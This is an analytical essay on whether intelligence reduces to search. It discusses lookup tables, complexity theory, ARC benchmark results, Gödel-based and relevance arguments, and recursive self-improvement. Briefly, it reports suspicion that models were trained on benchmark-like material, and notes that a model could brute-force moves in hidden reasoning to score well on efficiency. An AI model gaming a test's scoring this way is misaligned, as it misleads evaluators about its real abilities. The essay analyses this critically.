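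Block anticipated the repair. If it requires a system to avoid exponential growth altogether, people might fail, because human thinking may only postpone that growth long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some compressed version of his machine might pass. He also describes a computer that simulates every particle in a person's body. Its work need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, yet Block thinks it would be calculating trajectories, not thinking. This judgement is less convincing than the one about the table, because the simulation would reproduce everything that happens in the person's brain.

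Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, contrasts two books for a simpler task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A lists the answer to every possible sum, so it needs 10^200 entries, more than the universe could hold. Book B has a table of the 100 sums of two digits and four short procedures for working through the columns and carrying. To add 47, 38 and 25, the reader adds 7, 8 and 5, writes 0, carries 2, and then adds 2, 4, 3 and 2 to get 11, so the answer is 110. For twenty ten-digit numbers, repeating these procedures takes 600 lookups in the small table.

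Levesque agrees that someone who used Book A would not be adding. Someone who followed Book B would be, even if they had never heard of arithmetic. But whether someone is adding does not depend only on the size of the table. Another of his books contains a table of the sums of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10^20 entries, and gives instructions for using it repeatedly on a longer list. Levesque still calls this adding, because the method breaks the problem into parts and would work for lists of any length with little change.

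He concludes that nothing that could exist would produce such sums without adding, and that unrestricted conversation is even harder to fake. The second claim is less secure, because we know what adding consists of but have no comparable account of conversation. Still, today's language models can't be storing a reply to each of 10^143 messages, because a network with hundreds of billions of weights is far too small. They have to construct most replies from parts, though they could still be recalling many of those parts.

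### Problems that grow exponentially harder

Suppose a salesperson has to visit 20 cities and return to the first. There are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about two years. With 25 cities it would need about ten million years.

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Given a route, a computer can quickly add up the distances and check whether the total is below some limit. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. The leading candidates for such problems are the NP-complete ones, which include the travelling salesperson problem and Sudoku on grids of any size. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would lead to a polynomial-time method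 for every problem in NP.

Finding a mathematical proof of limited length is another NP-complete problem. As Aaronson recounts, the logician Kurt Gödel noticed in 1956 that a fast general method for finding such proofs would let machines take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. If P and NP are different, no such method exists, and for some search problems no program can solve every case both quickly and exactly.

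Some critics argue that AI can't become much more powerful than people because most important tasks are of this hard kind. Even a far better mind, they say, would solve only slightly larger problems than we do, gain only slightly more from solving them, and have little more effect on the world. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen sets out this argument, with the technologist Ramez Naam as its main representative, and attacks nearly every step.

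Gwern first replies that the theory concerns exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. Programs have found the shortest possible route through 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, they found a route within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest, a difference that would hardly matter to a shipping company. Chess and Go are also very hard in theory, but machines have surpassed people at both.

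Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of a leading program in 2016. At those ratings, the program would be expected to score about 94 per cent of the points against Carlsen. If there were no draws, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. An advantage in business or research can similarly accumulate, since the winner of one round starts the next with more resources.

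The critics' argument also overlooks that people face the same limits. Aaronson sees no reason to think that humans can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. If they could, they could also factor enormous numbers efficiently, but computers are better at that than people are. Gwern points out that a human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and that humans transformed the planet even though each addition of neurons probably brought diminishing returns.

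People do have an advantage where noticing a pattern removes the need for search, as in Newell and Simon's domino problem. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with one to a hole. Aaronson says programs that solve logical puzzles would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps, and theorists have proved that large classes of such programs can't do better. A program that counted the pigeons and the holes would finish at once, so the obstacle lies in those methods rather than in computation generally.

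Gwern's replies refute the argument as a general proof, but they do not show that any particular kind of progress will be fast, because some important tasks may have neither good approximations nor useful patterns.

### Is learning to think like a person intractable?

A more recent argument applies complexity theory to learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, but claim to prove that no practical method can learn it from data. Their theorem challenges the idea that a short recipe for learning, plus enough examples, will produce a mind.

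Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw perfect samples of what people do in various situations. The engineer has to find a program, within a length limit, whose behaviour is human-like noticeably more often than chance. They show that a fast method for doing this could also distinguish data that a short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than chance. Theorists had already shown that making this distinction is as hard as solving NP-complete problems, so learning human-like behaviour must be hard as well.

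Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof requires a method that works for any distribution of situations and behaviours, but human behaviour has a particular distribution, which may be much easier to learn. He thinks the proof would be hard to repair because that would require defining "human-like" exactly and accounting for the kinds of pattern that a particular learning system tends to find first.

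The objection seems correct. A proof that covers every possible distribution has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch theorem, because it counts cases that don't resemble the one that matters. Human behaviour could still turn out to be too hard to learn from data, but showing that would take evidence about human behaviour.

### Search on the ARC puzzles

Among tests meant to resist brute force, the ARC puzzles have the longest record of its use. A stored list of answers doesn't help, because every puzzle has its own rule.

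Brute force did best at the beginning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that 913 teams entered the first contest in 2020 and that the winner solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles. The winning program searched blindly through combinations of operations that people had written. Such a program can test each chain of operations on a puzzle's examples and use one that reproduces them all. If its library held 100 operations, such as flipping the grid or cropping it to one object, there would be a million chains of three operations and 10 billion chains of five. The program would quickly solve puzzles with short solutions, but each further operation would multiply the work by 100.

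The 20 per cent score overstates what blind search can do, because people chose the operations with these puzzles in mind. Even so, the approach dominated for three years. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with neural networks that kept training during the test.

OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, went further that December. Chollet's announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, reported that o3 scored 75.7 per cent with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computing power. The extra computation roughly halved the share of puzzles it got wrong, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. Each doubling of computing power added about 1.6 percentage points on average, a gain about as modest as the third of a turn that a doubling added in chess.

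More attempts helped, but o3 achieved most of its score with six. Chollet said that using more computing power on the older GPT-4 would not have produced these results. Repeated attempts were useful because of what o3 had learned in training.

The cost then fell quickly. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation put o3's expensive setting at about $4,500 a puzzle, and reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5 per cent at $11.64 a puzzle. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports that Google's model scored 98 per cent at $0.52 a puzzle. That is a higher score than o3's for less than one eight-thousandth of the cost.

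Chips did not improve nearly that fast, so most of the saving must come from better models or lower prices for using them. Some of the search may also have moved into training, which the cost per puzzle does not include. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The model would then have little left to work out during the test.

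The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. It cites one run of Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, yet the model used the correct colours in its reasoning. This suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material, but does not show how much that material raised its score. In Chollet's terms, such a model has gained skill rather than intelligence.

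### A test that counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, click a cell, or both.

Blind play quickly becomes hopeless when a game allows clicking. A single click has 4,096 options, so there are about 10^36 sequences of ten clicks. A game with five keys has fewer than 10 million sequences of ten moves, which a computer could in principle try if moves carried no penalty.

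The scoring makes moves expensive. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation takes a somewhat better than typical result on each level as the human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the level score is

S = (the smaller of 1.15 and h/a)².

A system that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned on earlier ones. The table shows a made-up game in which the human baseline is 10 actions on every level.

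| Level | Weight | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | Not finished | 0 |

The weighted average is 2.5/15, or about 17 per cent, although the AI finished four of the five levels. If it had matched the baseline on those four, it would have scored 67 per cent.

The foundation also stops a run at five times the human number of actions, and it tried to exclude levels that random play solves more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leeway for the easy opening levels. A system that tries moves at random will therefore score close to zero.

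### What happened to StochasticGoose

Search had done well in a preview contest in the summer of 2025. StochasticGoose, by Dries Smit of the research company Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58 per cent and completed 18 levels. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those. If only 20 of the 4,096 cells respond to a click, trying only those cells cuts the number of possible ten-click sequences from about 10^36 to about 10^13. The second-placed program, which built a map of the states it had seen, scored 6.71 per cent.

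The ARC Prize Foundation calls both programs informed search, because they explored widely to try to find a winning combination. The description of an episode of MLST, a podcast sponsored by Tufa Labs, calls StochasticGoose brute force. By the definition used here, it was search with one weak heuristic, that moves which change the picture are more likely to be useful than moves that do nothing.

According to MLST, StochasticGoose collapsed once the organisers began scoring how efficiently it used actions and added games it had not seen. One would expect this if it had won by making many moves. But the organisers made both changes at once, so the collapse does not show how much each contributed.

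### From half a per cent to 99.9

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading AI models, 0.50 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 98 per cent on the original puzzles, got 0.40 per cent. Because of the limit on actions, a model scores at least about 4 per cent on any level it finishes, so these models must have left nearly all the levels unfinished rather than just finishing them slowly.

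The scores rose within months. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 30.16 per cent for that model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses features designed by OpenAI. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages the information it receives. The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare companies, so 62.7 per cent is the score to compare with those of other companies' models.

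A system could score 62.7 per cent by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline, or by matching people on most games and failing the rest. Astra scored 99.9 per cent, using about as many actions as the baseline, or fewer, on almost every level.

The model was the same in both tests, so the difference of 37 points came from the harness. OpenAI's features manage the model's context, the text it has in view at any moment. Each picture in these games has 4,096 cells, so a record of a hundred moves is too long for the model to keep in full. Astra may therefore have lost points on the Standard harness mostly because it forgot what it had learned.

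Harnesses can also contain human knowledge of the games. In the foundation's own tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another. Researchers had built the harness around a few public games, and it helped only on games that suited its strategy. Astra's result is more impressive because it covers hidden games that differ from the public ones. Still, we can't tell from the scores alone whether Astra improved at learning in general or had practised on many invented games of a similar kind. OpenAI says Astra saturates the test, while the foundation says it is not claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence.

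### Fewer actions, but how much computation?

On ARC-AGI-3, only moves reduce a model's score, however long it reasons between them. After a few moves, a model could form a theory of the rules, try millions of sequences in its reasoning or in a program, and then play only the best one. It would get an excellent score for efficiency while relying on brute force.

So the rise to 99.9 per cent is strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar games from about as little interaction as people need, but much weaker evidence about how it does so. Researchers would also have to measure the computation behind each move and the earlier training to tell guided search from brute force. Similarly, the published cost for the original puzzles covers the test but not the training.

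The difference between moves and computation also matters for self-improvement. Brute force may work well enough when an AI system can test its changes in seconds. But when each test takes weeks, the system, like a player with a strict limit on moves, has to learn as much as possible from each one. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging for research with such slow tests, but only to the extent that AI research resembles a game whose rules a player can work out in a few minutes.

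## Arguments that no procedure could be enough

If intelligence is not a procedure, better heuristics and faster computers make no difference. Most people who argue that it is not a procedure attack the computability reading, the view that some program could do everything intelligence does. If that reading is false, so are the compactness and brute-force readings, because a short program and a blind search are both programs.

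### Where the first algorithm comes from

*AI is not enough*, a post on LessWrong, argues that algorithms can't account for their own discovery:

1. If an algorithm can solve a problem, something has to find that algorithm.
2. Whatever finds it is either another algorithm or something non-algorithmic.
3. If it is always another algorithm, the chain goes back forever.
4. The chain can't go back forever, so something non-algorithmic must come first.
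5. An AI has nothing but algorithms, so AI alone can't keep producing more intelligent systems.

The first premise is doubtful because an algorithm can exist without anything having found it. A sorting program comes from a programmer, the programmer's brain comes from evolution, and evolution comes from chemistry and physics. Nobody had to discover copying with errors before organisms could do it. One commenter added that the laws of physics are also algorithmic, as far as anyone knows, so the chain can end there. The post's author conceded that the argument fails if the laws of nature are an algorithm that is simply there, but objected that such laws would be arbitrary and that a deeper order must lie behind them. That may be true, but the regress argument doesn't support it.

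Another commenter applied the same reasoning to human minds. If minds are non-algorithmic, something had to find the non-algorithm they use, and that something must have been algorithmic. The author answered that the chain ends in something indeterminate, as quantum mechanics might suggest. But if minds can have an unexplained starting point, there is no reason algorithms can't have one too.

The argument also shifts between two senses of "algorithm". In the narrow sense, an algorithm is a method that provably accomplishes a stated task, like the truth-table test. In the wide sense, it is any describable process that sometimes finishes, with or without a guarantee. The commenter who drew this distinction classed human intelligence as an algorithm in the wide sense. The claim that an AI has nothing but algorithms is true only in the wide sense, which includes trial and error. But the claim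 that no algorithm can find better AI systems is plausible only in the narrow sense, since nobody has a method guaranteed to find them. The conclusion requires both claims to be true in the same sense.

A process can produce an algorithm with a guarantee even if the process itself has none. The commenter imagined a program that mutates code, runs it in isolation and tries to prove that it meets a specification. The program might never succeed, but any code it produced would come with a proof.

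The post's main example is the axioms of arithmetic, such as "every number has a successor", which it says no AI could invent because nothing weaker implies them. But Giuseppe Peano, who published them in 1889, did not derive them from anything weaker either. A program that prints every short sentence in the language of arithmetic will eventually print the axioms. Picking them out is harder, but a program might do it by looking for a short list of sentences that implies many known facts, such as 2 + 3 = 5, and no known falsehoods.

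### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows minds are not machines. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved in 1931 that for every consistent formal system F with a certain amount of arithmetic, there is a true sentence of arithmetic that F can't prove.

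Gödel constructed such a sentence, G(F), which amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), F could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G(F), which is exactly what G(F) states, so G(F) is true. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F can't prove its own consistency either.

Lucas's argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* presents it, is roughly this:

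1. Any machine that produces theorems of arithmetic corresponds to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine can't produce G(F).
3. A human being can see that G(F) is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Adding G(F) to the machine's axioms does not help, because the new system has its own Gödel sentence. The same is true after adding an infinite list of Gödel sentences by a rule.

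The third premise is the disputed one. Gödel's proof shows that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that much too. To conclude that G(F) is true, a person has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians have good grounds for believing this about ordinary arithmetic. But if F is supposed to capture all of a person's mathematical reasoning, the person would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. The second theorem implies that a person who is such a system can't prove that. Krajewski (2020) accepts that Gödel's work implies we can't prove our own consistency.

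Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could end up asserting anything, which people don't do. But someone's beliefs could contain a contradiction so deep that they never reason from it. Lucas also suggested that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all, but assuming they are consistent doesn't mean they know it.

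Another gap, which the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out, is that nobody can write down G(F) without knowing F, and the program that a human mind runs might be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas thought that other mathematicians and computers could help. C. H. Whiteley showed that humans have a limit similar to the machine's, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Other people can see that the sentence is true, while Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but this is hardly evidence that their minds are of a different kind from his.

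The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that F captures the mathematician's reasoning.
3. The mathematician can therefore see that G(F′) is true.
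4. But F′ can't prove G(F′), and the mathematician's reasoning is now that of F′.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures the mathematician's reasoning.

Penrose's second step again requires self-knowledge. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that claiming to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction. If it does so on its own, Penrose's contradiction is no evidence against the first step. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that mathematicians are not sound in practice. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose answered that only "unassailable" truths count, not correctable mistakes. McDermott found this too vague, and mathematicians do seem to lack a reliable way to tell which of their beliefs are unassailable.

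*A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the argument fallacious and "a thoroughly dead horse". Gödel concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. His theorems don't settle which of these is true.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his doubts about AI on everyday skills. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that programs for digital computers exclude three human abilities: background awareness of things outside the focus of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. His later essay *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) concentrates on relevance:

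1. To act sensibly in an everyday situation, people have to know which facts matter.
2. A program can pick out those facts only by using rules or stored descriptions.
3. Each rule fits only some situations, so the program needs another rule to recognise the situation, and so on without end.
4. People avoid this regress because experience teaches them to see directly what a situation calls for.
5. So everyday skill doesn't consist of applying rules, and programs that apply rules can't match it.

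Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, proposed giving programs "frames", descriptions of typical situations with the facts that normally matter in each. A birthday-party frame would include cake and presents. But a program first has to distinguish a birthday party from a wedding or a busy bakery, and Dreyfus objected that it would need another frame to do that.

One version of this difficulty is the frame problem. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes it as the problem of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant in context. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first raised it in AI, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, without taking into account that the bomb is on it too. An improved robot works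 out the consequences of its actions, but is still proving irrelevant ones, such as that the walls won't change colour, when the bomb goes off. A third does nothing because it is busy listing the consequences it should ignore.

Dreyfus thought that some researchers had avoided this problem without solving it. Rodney Brooks built robots that consulted their sensors instead of an internal model, so they had no model to go out of date. But the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings. Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote a program that played a computer game about kicking blocks of ice. A nearby block could trigger the program to kick, but Agre and Chapman had decided beforehand what could be relevant, and the program learned nothing.

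Neural networks avoid Dreyfus's second premise. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a language model can link "it" to the trophy even though no programmer wrote a rule about luggage. Training adjusted the model's weights until it could pick out the words that matter for predicting the next one. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) proposes that AI systems can learn what is relevant more generally, from feedback as they interact with physical or abstract environments. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted neural networks with attempts to write down the mind's rules.

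In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four areas where Dreyfus had seen AI stagnate in 1965. He judged that neural networks now outperform people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving. Later results, such as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, have made his judgment about problem solving less certain.

Dreyfus seems to have been largely right about hand-written rules but wrong about digital computers. He expected that some intelligent activities would need "computers of an entirely different sort", but trained networks run on ordinary ones. These networks are still procedures, because every step is exact arithmetic, even though none of the instructions is about cake or presents.

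### Relevance realization

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, apply a similar argument to all living things. One of them, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, had earlier developed "relevance realization" as a theory of how people manage to focus on what matters. They distinguish a small world, where every problem has an exact definition, from the large world in which organisms live. Their argument is roughly this:

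1. Nobody can list in advance all the features of the large world that might matter to an organism.
2. An algorithm works only within a small world that somebody has defined for it.
3. Choosing the right small world is another problem, and an algorithm would need another defined world to solve it, and so on forever.
4. Organisms do pick out what is relevant.
5. So they don't do it by an algorithm, and their agency and cognition are not computational at heart.

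The argument challenges Newell and Simon directly. A heuristic such as "try the nearest shop first" helps only someone who has already decided that shops and distances matter. Jaeger and colleagues also argue that things are relevant only to a being with goals of its own. In their view, only organisms have such goals, because they must keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive.

However, the regress in the third premise can end the same way as the one in *AI is not enough*. Jaeger and colleagues write that bacteria can tell what is good or bad for them because of trial and error by countless ancestors. If a bacterium can inherit its starting point, a machine could get one from training. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that evolution creates new possibilities, while an algorithm only explores possibilities that somebody has already defined.

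That reply depends on the second premise, which seems too strong because fixed operations don't necessarily limit a system to fixed subjects. A language model's small world consists of tokens, but people can use tokens to describe almost any situation, including ones nobody foresaw. A commenter on *AI is not enough* made a similar point about arithmetic. A processor that handles only 64 bits at a time can still calculate with far larger numbers if its program combines many small operations.

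Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization but argue that they cannot capture all of it. They also allow that the rules of an algorithm's world may contain a problem only "implicitly". This makes their claim hard to test, because whenever a machine solves a problem, one could say that its training implicitly contained that problem.

### How far learned systems answer the argument

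*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) poses the frame problem to language models as a written prompt that describes a situation and asks what matters in it. Such tests of relevance are limited because whoever writes the prompt has already left out most of the world.

*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes R3CON, a harness based on Vervaeke's theory for answering questions about document collections too long for a model to read at once. The model first summarises what each document contributes to the question. It then rereads each document alongside the first summaries of all the others and writes a new summary. Next, it designs a table or other structure for the information, fills it in, and writes code to find the answer.

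Theologitis and colleagues give the example of naming everyone Dracula kills on his voyage to England and during his stay there. In Bram Stoker's novel, a newspaper reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm of a ship, and the captain writes in his log that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. On the first reading, the model records only that an unnamed helmsman has died. On the second, when it also has a summary of the log, it identifies him as the captain. R3CON found all 13 victims, while the nine systems they compared it with all missed the deaths on the ship.

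R3CON also beat the best of the other systems by about 20 percentage points on one set of questions and 8 on another. These results are good evidence that a program can revise what it treats as relevant as it gets more information, without a regress of rules. They are a better answer to Dreyfus than to Jaeger and colleagues, because people supplied the question, the documents and the order of the steps, so R3CON did not have to decide what problem to work on. Jaeger and colleagues also regard earlier versions of relevance realization as still computational, so they could accept that a program implements one of those.

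ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the disputed case because its players have to discover the goal, but a designer still set that goal. No comparable test shows whether a machine can choose worthwhile problems in the real world.

### Deutsch on creating explanations

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012) that AI researchers misunderstand how knowledge grows. A version of his argument that bears on search is this:

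1. Intelligence of the human kind consists in creating explanations.
2. People don't derive explanations from data. They guess them and then criticise the guesses.
3. A search only goes through a space of candidates that somebody has already defined.
4. A new explanation often uses concepts that nobody had when they defined the space.
5. So searching a given space is not the same as creating explanations, however fast the search.

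In one of Deutsch's examples, every calendar he had seen for decades showed a year beginning with 19. Extending that pattern would have led him to expect 19 again, but he was not surprised by the year 2000 because he knew how calendars work.

Unlike Lucas, Deutsch thinks a machine could do everything a mind does. He holds that a computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain, so some program must be able to create explanations, though nobody yet knows how to write it. He therefore accepts the computability reading and denies only that current methods amount to such a program.

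The usual reply is that a program can also search for the space. Newell and Simon suggested this for the domino problem, where the solver has to find a new way to represent the board. This does not require an endless series of larger spaces, because a universal machine can run any program. The space of all programs therefore already includes every theory that a computer could state and use, along with concepts nobody has thought of.

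Deutsch's argument still holds as a point about testing. Some of the possible texts of a given length are excellent explanations, but almost all are gibberish. Deutsch suggests that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. Nobody has turned that into a test a program could apply to every candidate text. The argument is therefore strong against blind search, but much weaker against a system that has learned which guesses are worth making.

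### Understanding and capability

Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, concerns something else:

1. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow a program's instructions for handling Chinese characters, and give written replies as good as a native speaker's.
2. That person would not understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

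A common objection is to how the argument uses the second premise. The person may be only one part of a larger system that does understand, just as a single brain cell understands nothing but belongs to a brain that does. Either way, the first premise is that the program can do everything a Chinese speaker could do in writing, so the argument is about what such a system understands, not what it can achieve. Block's lookup table raised the same issue about intelligence.

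### Which arguments would limit self-improvement

Self-improvement could proceed even if Searle is right, because a system that designed better chips and training methods without understanding them would still have them. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong collection of objections and replies, quotes Chalmers's suggestion to measure intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets Searle's objection aside.

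If the regress argument is right, something non-algorithmic is needed at the start, but human programmers could supply it, and everything after that could be algorithmic. *AI is not enough* also claims that there is always a better starting program that no algorithm can find. That would limit each self-improving system, but the limit could be far above human ability.

The Lucas-Penrose argument would set a more definite limit. A system that rewrites itself without outside input still amounts to one fixed program, however much its code changes. If everything its versions prove is consistent, there is at least one true sentence of arithmetic that none of them can prove. But designing a faster chip is unlikely to depend on proving that sentence. The argument would matter more if, as Penrose believes, computation cannot produce mathematical understanding in general. Even then, Chalmers points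 out, Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system using non-algorithmic quantum processes, and engineers might build machines that use them too.

Whether or not Lucas is right, Gödel's second theorem limits a system that replaces itself only with successors whose reasoning it can prove consistent. Such a system can't approve a successor that uses all of the system's own axioms, because that would mean proving its own consistency, which the theorem rules out if the system is consistent. To approve one, it would have to rely on tests or accept some risk, as human engineers do.

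The arguments from relevance could limit self-improvement more severely, because research involves deciding which results matter and what to try next. Suppose an AI project takes 100 days, and people need 10 of them for those decisions. Even if machines did all the other work instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speedup would be at most tenfold. Dreyfus's argument would apply only to systems built from hand-written rules. The argument from Jaeger and colleagues would apply to every algorithm, but people could still set a well-defined target, such as fewer errors for the same computing power, and let the machine pursue it. A system might improve a great deal within a small world like that.

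Deutsch's view implies a delay of unknown length, because someone must first work out how creativity operates. After that, he would expect machines to be able to explain whatever people can. He sees "no reason to single out AI as a mould-breaking technology", because there are already billions of humans. The LessWrong collection replies that machines would be faster than people, easier to copy and better at coordinating their goals. Those advantages could speed up self-improvement even if machines had no kind of thought that people lack.

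## When repeated self-improvement compounds

I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) spells out a missing step. If people designed the first such machine, a better designer could design a better one. The machine is a better designer than people, so it can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

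Chalmers restates the argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Soon" means within decades, and each premise allows for exceptions such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: whenever a system's intelligence rises by some percentage, its skill at designing intelligent systems rises by the same percentage. Suppose version 1 of a system designs version 2, which is 10 per cent more intelligent. If the thesis is true, the best system version 2 can design is 10 per cent more intelligent than the best version 1 can. Version 3 is therefore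 10 per cent more intelligent than version 2, and so on.

Without the thesis, Good's argument shows that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better. Chalmers accepts that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if each gain is smaller than the last, such as 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5.

### Fifty rounds of improvement

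The size of each gain relative to the last makes an enormous difference. In this table, a system starts with an intelligence of 1.

| Gain in each round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.59 | 117 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, each half the last | 1.21 | 1.21 | Stops near 1.21 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, or 10% divided by the number of the round | 1.33 | 1.56 | No limit, but doubling takes about 620 rounds |
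| 10%, 11%, 12%, rising by one point | 3.86 | About 2 million | No limit |

All four rows are consistent with Good's argument, because each machine is better than the one before. The proportionality thesis describes the first row, where the percentage improvement is the same each round, so the amount of improvement grows from 0.1 in the first round to 10.7 in the fiftieth.

### Why some self-improving programs stall

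An optimising compiler that works on its own code soon stops getting faster because each version has the same set of optimisations as the one before. The gains last a little longer if the compiler normally runs out of time before it has tried them all, because a faster version can try more. But if the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster and each gain leads to another a fifth as large, the total gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and never passes 25.

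Gains compound only if they keep going back into whatever produces them. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares the compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Their income rises once, to $100,500. If someone instead owns $100,000 of bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, their holdings grow by 4 per cent a year and reach about $711,000 after 50 years.

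Yudkowsky suggests testing for this kind of feedback by adding to the total from outside and seeing whether growth speeds up. He guessed that if the chip maker Intel had received computers from ten years in the future, its engineers would have needed about 17 months instead of 18 to double the power of their chips. Computing power was growing exponentially, but in his view better computers were not the main cause. By contrast, if the engineers were programs running on Intel's own chips, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. A commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips without modern computers, and Yudkowsky admitted he had only partial knowledge of the industry. The test is useful even if his guess was wrong, because it separates compounding from growth that merely looks exponential.

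EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, had heuristics for finding new heuristics, and it could apply them to any heuristic, including themselves. For example, it started with "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". EURISKO worked on circuit design and won a championship in Traveller, a game of space warfare, without having played against a human before. But its discoveries eventually stopped leading to enough new ones, even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad heuristics.

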